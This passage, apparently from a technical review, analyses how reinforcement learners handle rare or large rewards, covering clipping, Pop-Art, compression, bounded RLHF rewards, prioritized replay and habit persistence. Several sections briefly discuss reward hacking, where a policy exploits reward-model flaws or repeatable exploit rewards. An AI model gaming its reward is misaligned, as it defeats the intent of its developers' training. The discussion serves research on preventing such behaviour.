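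This explanation may be incomplete. Neglecting late rewards alone would make both estimates too low, but Veselý and colleagues report that the network overestimated the peak path. Repeating the experiment with a standard trace, or with the large reward at the eighth step, would help separate the two effects. The paper concludes that adaptive optimizers are necessary for rational value estimation, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one small network and one environment.

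The peak was also not a rare event. That path gave a reward of 10 on every visit throughout the experiment, so the experiment does not show residue. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested rare large targets by training a network to convert binary numbers into ordinary ones. The usual targets ran from 0 to 1,023, but every thousandth example had a target of 65,535. RMSprop gave little protection and performed much like plain gradient descent, possibly because its running average of squared gradients adapts to a peak that keeps coming back but is still small when a rare event arrives. If the newest squared gradient has a weight of 0.01 in that average, a sudden large gradient can produce a step ten times the normal size.

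### Clipping rewards in Atari agents

*Reward clipping* limits the size of a reward before the agent learns from it. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used an early form of it in the deep Q-network (DQN), which combines Q-learning with a neural network that takes screen images as input. They wanted to use the same training settings for seven video games with very different scores, so during training they changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. The agent outperformed earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. Mnih and colleagues warned that clipping left the agent unable to distinguish a large reward from a small one.

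Later versions of DQN clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points, which clipping reduces to 1. If no reward is negative and every positive reward is at least 1, the agent learns to collect rewards as often as possible, whatever their size. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that this happens to suit many Atari games and reports a much higher mean score with clipping than with the alternatives it compared.

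In the slot machine example, clipping rewards at 1 keeps a rare $50 payout from drawing the learner to the worse arm. The payout counts as 1, which equals the baseline, so the learner's probability of choosing arm 2 stays at 5% instead of jumping to 84.7%. But if arm 2 paid $200 at the same odds, it would average $2 a pull, twice as much as arm 1. The learner would still receive a reward of only 1 once in 100 pulls, so it would learn to avoid the better arm.

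A different cap would not fix both machines. With a cap of *c* dollars, the $200 arm appears to average *c*/100 dollars, so it looks better than a reliable $1 only if the cap is above $100. A cap that high would not reduce the $50 jackpot.

Clipping can also make a learner more likely to exploit some flaws in a reward function. If rewards are capped at 1, an exploit that earns 1 point on every step keeps its full value, while finishing a level for 1,000 points counts the same as one step of the exploit. The cap limits the effect of a single huge reward, but the learner can still form a habit from small rewards that it can earn repeatedly.

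### Normalizing with Pop-Art

Van Hasselt and colleagues developed Pop-Art to let a network learn from unclipped rewards. The method keeps running statistics of the targets, the values that the network should predict. For a new target *Y*, it updates

μ ← (1 − β)μ + β*Y*, ν ← (1 − β)ν + β*Y*², σ² = ν − μ²,

and trains the network on (*Y* − μ)/σ. The parameter β sets how quickly the statistics change. Whenever they do, Pop-Art also adjusts the last layer so that the network's predictions in the original units stay the same. Its weights *w* become σ*w*/σ′ and its offset *b* becomes (σ*b* + μ − μ′)/σ′, where the primes mark the new statistics. Without this correction, one large target would alter the predictions for every input.

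Because the statistics change before the network learns from the new target, the normalized target can never exceed √((1 − β)/β), which is 9.95 when β = 0.01. If all earlier rewards were zero, the first nonzero reward is normalized to exactly this limit, whether it is $50 or $5 million. After a first jackpot of $50, however, σ is about $5, so a $1 difference between ordinary rewards shrinks to 0.2 until the statistics recover. One rare reward can therefore slow later learning without making any particular action more common.

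In the binary-number experiment, plain gradient descent needed a very small learning rate to stay stable when the rare large targets appeared, so it barely improved between them. Normalization without the last-layer correction allowed faster learning, but errors on ordinary inputs rose after each large target. Pop-Art avoided both problems. Its best β was about 0.32, which limits the normalized target to about 1.5.

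Van Hasselt and colleagues then trained agents on 57 Atari games. Without clipping, typical gradient sizes differed between games by a factor of more than a million. Clipping reduced that factor to somewhat under 10,000, and Pop-Art with unclipped rewards reduced it to less than 100. The Pop-Art agent scored at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 games, with a median difference of 0.4 percentage points.

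In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts, while the clipped agent valued them no more than pellets. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent went straight for a valuable mothership, but the clipped agent earned more in the long run by shooting at anything that moved. Both agents gave little weight to rewards more than about a dozen seconds away, so training on unclipped rewards did not help the Pop-Art agent plan further ahead.

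Normalization matters more when one network has to learn many games at once. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained a single agent on all 57 games and kept separate statistics for each one. They also applied the normalization to the policy update, so that games with large scores would not dominate the policy. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human performance, the median scores were:

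| Agent | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Without Pop-Art | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| With Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

In a more recent test, *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) found that Pop-Art helped when rewards were unusually large but not when they were unusually small. On a simple game called Catch, an agent without Pop-Art scored 0.993 with ordinary rewards but only 0.002 when every reward was 1,000 times larger. With Pop-Art, it scored 0.996 at the larger scale. When rewards were 1,000 times smaller than usual, both agents played at about chance level. This test and the two Atari comparisons changed the scale of rewards throughout training, and none of them introduced a single exceptional reward and then withdrew it.

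### Compressing large values

Instead of cutting rewards off at a limit, a learner can compress them so that larger rewards still count for more. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, use the function

*h*(*z*) = sign(*z*)(√(|*z*| + 1) − 1) + 0.01*z*,

which grows roughly like a square root before the last term takes over. Their agent adds each reward to the discounted value of the next state in original units, and then compresses the sum. The training target is *h*(*r* + γ*h*⁻¹(*Q*)), where *Q* is the compressed value of the best next action. Knocking down ten pins in a bowling game therefore remains better than knocking down one, a distinction that clipping removes.

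In tests on six games, removing the compression left the agent stable but made its scores significantly worse. Replacing it with Pop-Art also gave worse scores overall. Pohlen and colleagues suggest that Pop-Art's statistics could not adapt in time, because their agent trained on human demonstrations with high rewards from the start. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compression later became the main way of handling unclipped rewards in Atari. One prominent agent, described in *Agent57* (2020), uses the same function.

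Pohlen and colleagues prove that compression preserves the best policy when the environment is deterministic. The proof does not cover stochastic environments, where averaging the compressed rewards can rank actions differently from averaging the original rewards. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (2019) makes the broader point that a non-linear transformation defines a different kind of value.

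The table shows the difference for the slot machine. Each entry is the average of the individually transformed payouts. The table also includes *symlog*, which *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) defines as sign(*x*) ln(|*x*| + 1).

| Treatment | Reliable $1 | 1% chance of $50 | 1% chance of $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Clip at 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
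| *h* | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Symlog | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

With every transformation in the table, the learner rejects both the bad $50 arm and the good $200 arm. The true break-even jackpot is $100, but with *h* the jackpot would have to exceed about $1,070 before the arm looked better than the reliable $1, and with symlog it would have to exceed 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 dollars. A logarithm helps in the coin-toss game because wealth compounds there, but it makes the learner far too cautious on the slot machine, where payouts add up.

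The result depends on where the learner applies the transformation. The PPO study trains its value network to predict symlog(*y*), where *y* is the return, and converts the output back to the original scale with the inverse function. With a squared-error loss, the network predicts about 4 cents for the $50 arm instead of 50 cents. If the policy update still uses the raw return, the jackpot's advantage remains close to $50, so compressing the value predictions would not prevent the initial jump.

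DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment, avoids the error in the average. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists a "symexp twohot" loss among the agent's techniques. The network assigns probabilities to a fixed set of widely spaced values and predicts their weighted average in the original units. It can therefore represent an average of 50 cents or $2 correctly, and the size of its gradient does not grow with the reward.

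### Bounded rewards for language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's preferences scores a language model's answers. These scores have no natural upper limit, and very high ones may reflect a flaw in the reward model more than a better answer. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, using PPO with a fixed ceiling on the reward, and found that a lower ceiling reduced reward hacking.

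They then replaced the ceiling with a smooth limit. Their method, Preference as Reward, uses

*r*_RL = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r* − *r*_ref))),

where *r* is the answer's score and *r*_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. An answer that matches the reference earns 0.5. One that scores 2 points higher earns 0.88, and one that scores 10 points higher earns 0.99995. Increasing the lead from 10 points to 100 therefore gains almost nothing.

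After one pass through the training data, Fu and colleagues compared each trained model with the model it started from. They used a separate language model to judge the answers, with a correction for length.

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Subtract the running mean, divide by the standard deviation | 0.03% |
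| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescale between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% |

Clipping failed completely here, even though a fixed ceiling had helped. One likely reason is that the clipping limits followed the running mean, so they rose as the policy found higher-scoring answers. Moving limits can't be the whole explanation, because the method based on the running minimum and maximum also had them and did well. Whether clipping works therefore depends partly on how its limits are set.

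The benefit also varied with the model and the algorithm. On another dataset, PPO without a bound collapsed when training Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while Preference as Reward kept both stable. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with or without the method. The method made less difference with GRPO, which has no learned value network. This supports Fu and colleagues' view that much of the benefit comes from more stable value estimates. The method did little to improve a run's best checkpoint, so its main advantage was keeping performance high for longer.

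These runs show how bounding the reward affects behavior that PPO reinforces over thousands of steps while the reward continues. They do not isolate the effect of a single extreme score or test what behavior remains after the reward stops. Bounding the reward would also do little to prevent a success from being magnified by division by the group's standard deviation.

### Clipping rewards, TD errors, gradients and probability ratios

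Researchers use "clipping" for limits at four points in the update. Reward clipping changes what the learner maximizes. TD-error clipping leaves the reward unchanged but limits how much one unexpected outcome can change a prediction. DQN's successors used both. If clipping keeps the TD error between -1 and 1, the estimated value of arm 2 settles at about 1 cent whether the jackpot is $50 or $200, because that is where the rare upward steps balance the frequent downward ones.

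*Gradient clipping* shortens the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit, which Fu and colleagues set at 5. If one high-reward sample in a large batch makes the gradient ten times longer than the limit, clipping cuts every sample's contribution to a tenth, including those of ordinary samples, and the high-reward sample still dominates the direction of the update.

*Probability-ratio clipping* is part of PPO, which usually takes several training steps on the same batch. The ratio ρ is an action's current probability divided by its probability when the learner collected the batch. For an advantage *A*, PPO maximizes the average of

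min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*).

With ε = 0.2, a batch stops reinforcing a successful action once the action's probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value. But ρ equals 1 at the first step, so the limit does not affect that step, however large the advantage is. Hessel and colleagues' agent uses another kind of ratio clipping, which limits the corrections for data collected by a slightly older policy but, like the first kind, does not cap the reward.

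The table applies each limit to the slot-machine learner from the policy-gradient calculation. The learner starts with a 5% probability of choosing arm 2 and takes one step after a jackpot. The reward minus the baseline serves as the TD error.

| Clipped quantity | Limit | Arm 2 after a $50 jackpot | Arm 2 after a $200 jackpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 84.7% | over 99.99% |
| Reward | 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
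| TD error | 1 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Gradient length | 5 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Probability ratio | 1.2 | 84.7% | over 99.99% |

Suppose a learner that hits a jackpot is compared with a copy that receives nothing for the same pull. Clipping the reward, the TD error or the gradient would reduce the initial gap between them from 80 percentage points to less than 3, so the learner would have much less to unlearn if the payouts stopped. However, it would also respond identically to both jackpots, and would abandon the $200 arm after enough losing pulls.

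## Experiments on replaying rare successes

Replay, or training again on stored experience, changes how many updates use a rare reward, whereas clipping limits the reward's effect on each update.

In the Atari version of DQN, the replay memory holds the last million *transitions*, each recording a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation. For every four new transitions, the network trains on 32 stored ones picked at random. It therefore trains on each transition eight times on average over the 250,000 updates before that transition is overwritten.

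Random picking treats jackpots and losing pulls alike, so it does not raise the jackpot's share of the training, but it does keep the jackpot in use long after the event. Suppose a learner values arm 2 of the slot machine at the average of the pulls in its memory, which holds one $50 jackpot and *n* losing pulls. Its estimate is then 50/(*n* + 1) dollars, which takes 50 losing pulls to fall below the reliable $1. The learner that had no memory and moved its estimate a tenth of the way toward each payout needed only 17.

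Replay makes the phrase "after the reward has stopped" ambiguous. If arm 2 stops paying while the jackpot is still in memory, the machine no longer rewards the arm, but training on the stored jackpot still does. In a twin run, the experimenter therefore has to clear the memory when the reward stops, or at least report how long the jackpot stayed in it.

### Prioritized replay

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, replaced random picking with a rule that favors surprising transitions. The priority of transition *i* is *pᵢ* = |δ*ᵢ*| + ε, where δ*ᵢ* is its TD error when the network last trained on it, and the small constant ε keeps the priority above zero. The probability of picking it is

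*P*(*i*) = *pᵢ*^α / Σ*ₖ* *pₖ*^α.

With α = 0 the choice is uniform, and with α = 1 it is proportional to the priority. Surprising transitions now appear more often in training than they did in the agent's experience, which biases the value estimates. To correct this, the method multiplies each update by an *importance weight*,

*wᵢ* = (1 / (*N* · *P*(*i*)))^β,

where *N* is the number of transitions in memory. At β = 1 the weight fully offsets the extra sampling. Schaul and colleagues used α = 0.6 on Atari and raised β steadily from 0.4 to 1 during training, on the theory that the bias matters most near the end.

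If a transition has a TD error of 50 and the typical error in memory is 0.1, prioritized replay samples it 500^0.6, or about 42, times as often as a typical transition. A correction exponent of 0.4 makes its weight about 4.4 times smaller than a typical transition's, so it has about 9 times the influence it would have under uniform replay. Full correction removes the extra influence on average, but the network then receives many small updates instead of a few large ones. Separately, the size of the error makes each update 500 times larger than usual before correction. Clipping the error at 1 reduces the sampling ratio to 10^0.6, or about 4.

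The method samples a rare high-reward transition more often only while its error stays large. It recalculates the error each time the network trains on the transition, so the transition loses priority as the network learns to predict the reward. New transitions also enter the memory with the highest priority already there, which reduces the rare transition's advantage until the network has trained on them.

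Replaying a rare success more often helps a great deal when the success is genuine. Schaul and colleagues built a test called Blind Cliffwalk, a row of *n* states with one right and one wrong action in each. A wrong action ends the episode, and only the last state gives a reward, so random play succeeds with probability 2^(−*n*). They filled a memory with transitions from random play, exactly one of which had earned the reward, and counted the updates that Q-learning needed to learn the correct values. Prioritized replay needed far fewer updates than uniform replay, and orders of magnitude fewer on the larger problems. The reward in this test is perfectly reliable, so the learner loses nothing by concentrating on one success.

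On Atari, prioritized replay improved DQN's score in 41 of 49 games and raised the median from 48% to 106% of human performance. It also raised the median for Double DQN, a stronger version of the agent, from 111% to 128% over 57 games, and made learning about twice as fast.

Those agents clipped both rewards and TD errors, so the runs provide little evidence about how the method handles an unusually large reward. Schaul and colleagues compared their rule with a version that sorts the memory by error and sets each transition's priority to 1 divided by its rank. They expected the rank-based version to be more robust to outliers, but the two performed similarly, and they suspected that clipping had already removed the outliers.

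Ranking makes the size of an outlier irrelevant, but the method still replays the outlier often. In a memory of a million transitions, with the experiments' ranking setting of α = 0.7, it picks the transition with the largest error about 4,800 times as often as uniform replay would, whether that error is 50 or 0.2.

### Rewards that stay surprising

Falling priorities protect the learner only if it can learn to predict the reward, and no learner can predict which pulls of arm 2 will pay out. When the learner correctly values the arm at 50 cents, a stored jackpot still has an error of $49.50, while a stored losing pull has an error of 50 cents. With α = 0.6, prioritized replay therefore picks each jackpot about 16 times as often as each losing pull, for as long as both are in memory.

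The extra picks pull the estimate away from the correct value. It settles where the upward and downward updates balance, at the value *v* that satisfies

0.01 · (50 − *v*)^(1 + α(1 − β)) = 0.99 · *v*^(1 + α(1 − β)).

The table gives the solution for a memory that contains jackpots at their true rate of one pull in a hundred.

| How the learner trains on its memory | Estimated value of arm 2 |
|---|---|
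| Uniform replay | $0.50 |
| Prioritized, no correction | $2.68 |
| Prioritized, β = 0.4 | $1.65 |
| Prioritized, β = 0.7 | $1.00 |
| Prioritized, β = 1 | $0.50 |
| Prioritized, β = 0.4, TD errors clipped at 1 | $0.03 |

On the schedule that Schaul and colleagues used, β reaches 0.7 halfway through training. Until then, the sampling rule would cause a learner without clipping to rate the worse arm above the reliable $1, even with a large and representative memory.

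Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, separate two sources of error. *Epistemic* uncertainty is the part that more learning can remove, and *aleatoric* uncertainty is the randomness that remains however much the agent learns. Their agent has ten prediction heads, each of which estimates a whole distribution of returns. The epistemic estimate *E* combines the disagreement among the heads with the squared gap between their average prediction and the training target. The aleatoric estimate *A* is the spread of the average distribution. The priority is

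*pᵢ* = ½ log(1 + *E*/*A*),

which is the information that one noisy observation gives about an unknown average when both the uncertainty and the noise follow bell curves.

One test used a bandit with five arms that all paid 2 on average, with noise that increased from arm to arm. Prioritizing by TD error spent much of the training on the noisiest arms and estimated the averages less accurately. The new priority did almost as well as an ideal rule that used each estimate's true error. Another test used a small maze with random rewards near the start and a large, reliable reward at the end. TD-error priority kept replaying the noisy squares, while the new priority concentrated on the later part of the route. TD-error priority still learned faster than uniform replay in the maze.

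On 57 Atari games, the new rule had a higher median score than every alternative tested, including the same ten-headed agent with TD-error priority. It did much better on Asterix and Chopper Command and slightly worse on Breakout and Krull. Each result is an average of three runs.

The rule would probably not stop a rare jackpot from dominating, however, because *E* still includes the gap between the prediction and the sampled reward. Suppose all ten heads correctly estimate arm 2's value, 50 cents, and its spread. A jackpot then has a priority of ½ log(100) = 2.3, and a losing pull has a priority of 0.005. With α = 0.6, the agent would replay the jackpot about 40 times as often as a losing pull, compared with 16 times under TD-error priority. Dividing by *A* stops the agent from replaying a noisy arm more than a quiet one, which is what the bandit tested, but it does not even out replay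 between lucky and unlucky pulls of the same arm.

Large errors may also mislead the actor in *actor-critic* methods, where a critic network estimates values and a separate policy network, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. In *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay*, Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2022) argue that a large TD error means the critic's estimate is wrong for the current or next state, so the actor should train on transitions with small errors. Their method outperformed ordinary prioritized replay on simulated control tasks. But their proof assumes that a perfect critic would have zero error on every transition. When rewards are random, a large error may instead mean only that the agent was lucky. On the slot machine, even a perfect critic is off by $49.50 whenever the jackpot comes up.

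### Repeating successes on purpose

TD-error priority uses the size of the error and ignores its sign, so a bad surprise gets the same priority as a good one of equal size. Schaul and colleagues tried giving more priority to good surprises, reasoning that there are many ways to do worse than expected and few ways to do better. Their preliminary tests were inconclusive, but other researchers have built methods around the idea.

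One method for replaying rare successes is *self-imitation learning*, which Oh and colleagues introduced in 2018. The agent stores past episodes, samples those with high returns more often, and makes an action more likely if the return that followed it exceeded the agent's current value estimate (Yamani, Xing and colleagues, *Repetition as Reinforcement*, 2026).

On the slot machine, this rule would skip every losing pull, since a payout of zero never exceeds the estimate. A stored jackpot would exceed it every time, so the extra updates could only push the learner toward arm 2. Only the learner's ordinary updates on new pulls would correct this. The rule is safe when the agent can get a high return again by repeating the same actions, which is roughly true in a game or simulation with little randomness.

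Yamani and colleagues propose a more active method, Instant Episode Repetition. When an episode sets a new record for total reward, the agent stores the sequence of actions and repeats it in a fixed number of following episodes, instead of choosing actions from its policy. Each repetition begins from a new starting state, so the results vary, and all of the new experience goes into the replay memory. The researchers added the method to two standard control algorithms, SAC and TD3, and tested it on simulated robots and on a real robot arm that moved an object. It outperformed both the unmodified algorithms and versions with self-imitation.

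Repeating the actions protects better against luck than training on the stored reward, because it produces new evidence. If a pull of arm 2 pays $50 and the agent repeats it ten times, there is a 90% chance that all ten repetitions pay nothing. In that case, the average reward in memory drops from $50 to $4.55, which is still too high but much closer to the true value. Ten more updates on the stored jackpot would have raised the arm's estimated value instead.

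A lucky record can also do harm because the method never lowers it. After a $50 fluke, an agent that learns to earn a reliable $40 per episode will not repeat what it did, since $40 is not a new record. The tests were unlikely to reveal this problem because several of the simulated tasks are deterministic apart from the starting state, so a record there mostly reflects good actions. A sensible modification would be to compare the average reward of the repetitions with the record before relying on the record.

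### Replay in language-model training

Language-model training usually discards each answer after one round of updates. Generating answers takes most of the computing time, so several groups have tried to reuse the good ones. This is difficult because the model changes quickly and may soon be very unlikely to produce the same answers.

In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected successes from one training run and used them in another. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, for 400 steps. The trained model then answered each question 64 times, and they kept the answers that a checker marked correct, requiring at least two per question. Then they restarted training from the original model. For each question, the model generated 16 new answers, and they added two of the stored answers to these.

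The two stored answers matter most when the model fails every new attempt. Under GRPO, 16 equal rewards give every answer an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from that question. Adding the two stored successes to the group raises the average reward to 0.11 and gives each success an advantage of 2.83, so the model can still learn from the question.

With replay, the model reached the first run's best score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, after 135 steps instead of 380. Its best score rose from 38.2% to 39.9%. Scores also rose from 19.8% to 22.3% on the 2025 AIME and from 77.0% to 82.2% on the 2023 AMC, an easier competition. The AIME figures are each run's peak, so those gains are somewhat less certain. Adding failed answers to the memory brought no further improvement. The stored successes came from a fully trained model, so most were probably not flukes, although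 a checker that looks only at the final answer would also accept a lucky guess.

*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) focuses on rare successes within a single run. Its method stores individual answers, uses the size of each answer's advantage as its priority, and samples answers in proportion to the square root of that priority (α = 0.5). If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. The correct answer therefore has seven times the priority of each wrong one and is picked about 2.6 times as often. Yoo, Park and colleagues deliberately leave out the importance weight, because fully correcting for the uneven sampling would cancel the intended preference for rare answers.

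The method limits its use of old data in two ways. It deletes any answer more than ten training steps old, and each batch contains all of the new answers plus only half as many replayed ones. A stored answer is therefore replayed about 0.5 times on average, compared with eight times in DQN. Even a rare success is likely to contribute to only a few extra updates.

The age limit also stops the method from using outdated advantages indefinitely, a problem that prioritized replay addresses by recalculating errors. A stored answer keeps the advantage it had when the model generated it. If the model learns to solve the question five steps later, the answer is no longer a rare success, but the method still treats it as one until the answer expires.

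Yoo and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3-Base and averaged their scores on five mathematics tests over three runs.

| Model size (parameters) | No replay | Random replay | Prioritized replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 11.2% | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 15.9% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| 4 billion | 27.8% | 26.9% | 29.4% |

The gains are small, and at 4 billion parameters the 1.7-point gain is smaller than the 2.3-point standard deviation between runs. The share of questions that the largest model solved at least once in 8 or 16 attempts rose more clearly, from 42.0% to 48.9%. In a single run with an 8-billion-parameter model, replay did not improve the average.

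Random replay did worse partly because it drew old and new answers from one pool, which let old answers crowd out new ones. When Yoo and colleagues combined that pool with their own priority rule, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 23.5%, below the 26.7% of a run without replay. Raising the age limit from 10 to 60 steps also lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 16.6% to 15.3%. These comparisons used one run each.

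Old answers can stay useful for much longer with different controls. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) generated a large set of answers and trained on it for 1,024 updates before generating more, where 4 is typical. With the usual limits on the probability ratio, clipping removed much of the training signal and accuracy stalled. With looser limits, the model learned quickly and then collapsed.

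They traced the collapse to answers with negative advantages. Repeated updates made parts of these answers extremely unlikely, and training on the text after those parts then became destabilizing. When they dropped such answers, training stayed stable, and the method matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models. So in this setting, repeatedly punishing old failures caused the instability, and the model could keep learning from old successes. This is consistent with the RLEP finding that replaying failures added nothing.

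*Headroom-Drift Replay* (Park and Chang, 2026) uses the current model to choose which past answers to train on again. It stores whole groups of answers and ranks them by *headroom*, which measures how much training can still raise the probability of the words in good answers and lower that of the words in bad ones. It then rejects any group whose word probabilities have changed too much since the model generated it. Most stored groups never returned to training, and a small minority accounted for most of the replays. Groups with a starting headroom above 0.8 returned to training about twice on average.

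Park and Chang also measured when *entropy collapse* began, the point at which a model's answers become nearly deterministic. They counted steps from when each run reached a training score of 0.40. Collapse began after 237 steps in the run with replay and after 207 in a run without replay that generated enough new answers to match the replay run's total batch size. They conclude that replay delays collapse, but collapse began after 318 steps in a run without replay that generated the same number of new answers as the replay run.

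Part of this difference comes from counting in steps. The replay run and the large-batch run made six weight updates per step, while the small-batch run made four. Collapse took about 1,420 weight updates with replay, 1,240 with the large batch and 1,270 with the small one. The replay run therefore lasted longest by this measure too, but the margin was modest and there was only one run of each kind. None of these language-model studies stopped rewarding a replayed behavior to see whether it persisted.

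### Memory after the reward changes

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) tested persistence directly, in much smaller networks and with frequent rewards. In each of 144 situations, a network chose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. For 20,000 rounds, rewards were based on a set of human judgments, and in 60 situations completing the task never earned a reward. Then, for 3,000 rounds, only completing the task earned a reward. Each situation came up about 139 times before the change and 21 times after it.

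All the networks took four training steps per round, with 64 records in each step. Networks with full replay drew these records from their entire history, and networks without replay used 64 copies of the newest record. Some networks learned to predict how likely a choice was to earn the reward, and acted on that prediction. The others learned by policy gradient.

When the rewards changed, the prediction networks chose the task less than 1% of the time in the 60 situations, with or without replay. After 500 more rounds, the networks without replay chose it 99.9% of the time. Those with full replay chose it only 12% of the time even after all 3,000 rounds. The difference was larger in the policy-gradient networks, where those without replay switched completely to the task and those with full replay almost always kept following the rule.

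The 12% is close to the task's share of the records in memory. By the end, the memory held about 139 records per situation that favored the rule and 21 that favored the task, which makes the task's share 13%. The network was largely reproducing these proportions, so it took longer to switch after a longer first phase. After 14, 139 and 1,389 exposures per situation in the first phase, the networks with full replay needed 15, 129 and 1,197 exposures in the second before they chose the task half the time. Keeping only the latest 2,000 records made them switch much faster.

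The policy-gradient result has a similar explanation. The memory stored each situation and the choice that had earned the reward, but not the choice the network had made. During replay, the network made a new choice and received a reward if that choice matched the stored one. Most of its training rewards in the second phase therefore still favored the rule, although the environment had stopped rewarding it.

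Persistence of this kind depends on the stored experience as well as the weights. Two networks that behave the same when the reward changes can behave very differently later if one continues to train on the old rewards. Deleting the stored experience when the reward changes would show how much of the habit persists through the weights alone. Results from the networks without replay suggest that very little may persist, but those networks also trained differently in the first phase, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deleting the stored experience.

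A single rare reward would influence this learner much less, because one record among 160 changes the proportions by less than a percentage point and the records do not include the size of the reward. That record's influence could rival that of the other 159 only if a priority rule kept selecting it.

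## Small agents after the reward is changed or removed

Several researchers have trained a small agent to earn a reward, then removed the reward and continued training. These experiments measure directly whether the learned behavior persists. In nearly all of them, though, the agent had earned the reward hundreds of times before the researchers removed it, so the results show how habits fade but don't isolate the effect of one rare reward.

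### A bonus removed from a maze

Walther, Diekmann and colleagues (2021), in *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, trained a deep Q-network to navigate a simulated T-shaped maze using camera images. Reaching the end of either arm earned 1 point, and for the first 300 trials the left arm earned 10 more. The bonus then ended, and training continued for 600 more trials without it. Since the two arms were otherwise worth the same, an agent that had never received the bonus should go left about half the time. This expected rate can substitute for the control copy in a twin run.

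For about 50 trials after the bonus stopped, the agents went left as reliably as before. The preference then faded over the next 300 trials. By the end, judging from the reported scores, the agents went left at most 63% of the time.

The habit could still return, however. The maze had red lighting while the bonus was available and white lighting for the 300 trials after the bonus stopped. When Walther and colleagues switched the lights back to red, still without the bonus, the agents went left 59% more often than at the end of the white phase. Psychologists call this *renewal*. The renewed preference also faded, since the agents now had unrewarded trials under red light too.

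Renewal depended on replay. The replay memory held up to 5,000 transitions, so the agents kept training on old trials in which the left arm had given the bonus under red light. The network fit both the old and new trials by learning to treat the two lighting conditions differently. Agents whose memory held only 150 transitions lost the preference faster and showed no renewal.

Kappel and Cheng (2025), in *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, found the same pattern in a more detailed maze with 238 positions. A reward of 20 points was available for 200 trials and then stopped. The agents' preference for the rewarded arm faded, then came back when the original lighting returned. It did not come back in a comparison where the lighting never changed. A twin run that measures *D*(*t*) only in the setting where the habit was extinguished could therefore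 show almost no residue, even though the original setting would still bring the behavior back.

Old records can also sustain a small effect for a long time. Brennan and colleagues ran their rule-following experiment in reverse, rewarding only task completion for 2,000 rounds and then using the human judgments for 20,000. At the end, networks with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time. The early rounds made up 9% of their memory, so the networks again seem to have reproduced the proportions in their records.

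In some agents, the amount of rewarded practice matters even without a memory of old trials. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) built an agent from two networks. One chooses the actions, and the other, which is under pressure to stay simple, gradually copies whatever the first does most often. The agent is penalized whenever the two disagree. Moskovitz and colleagues first rewarded one action, then gave the reward regardless of what the agent did. The longer the agent had trained before this change, the more slowly it gave up the action, because the second network had learned it too. Disabling the second network weakened the effect. In such an agent, one lucky reward would have little lasting effect unless it led the agent to repeat the action many times.

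### A large reward that stays available

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied whether large immediate rewards can keep an agent on a poor policy. They used the game Snake on an 8 × 8 grid, where the snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. An ordinary seed earned 20 points and added one cell to the snake. A "drug" fruit earned 30 points and added four cells in one version, and earned 120 points and added eight cells in another. The grid starts with 60 free cells, so filling it would earn 1,200 points with seeds, 900 with the 120-point fruit, and 450 with the 30-point fruit.

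Behzadan and colleagues trained tabular Q-learning agents, which store a separate value for each situation and action, for up to 22,000 iterations and repeated the training 20 times. Agents trained with worthless fruit kept improving, while the others leveled off at lower scores. In 100 test runs, the agents trained with valuable fruit ate slightly more fruit than seeds, but the difference was not significant.

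These agents were probably not making a mistake. They discounted future rewards by 10% per step, so a seed every five steps was worth only about 49 points in total. Taking 120 points at once may have been the best policy for their objective. The fruit also made the snake longer, which made the game harder and could by itself lower scores.

The experiment doesn't test the paper's formula for addiction either. The formula guarantees addictive behavior if (*k* − 1)/γ is greater than the number of free cells, where *k* is the fruit's reward divided by the seed's and γ is the discount factor. Behzadan and colleagues chose *k* = 6 to satisfy this condition, but (6 − 1)/0.9 is only 5.6, and there are 60 free cells. The fruit's reward would have to be more than 55 times the seed's.

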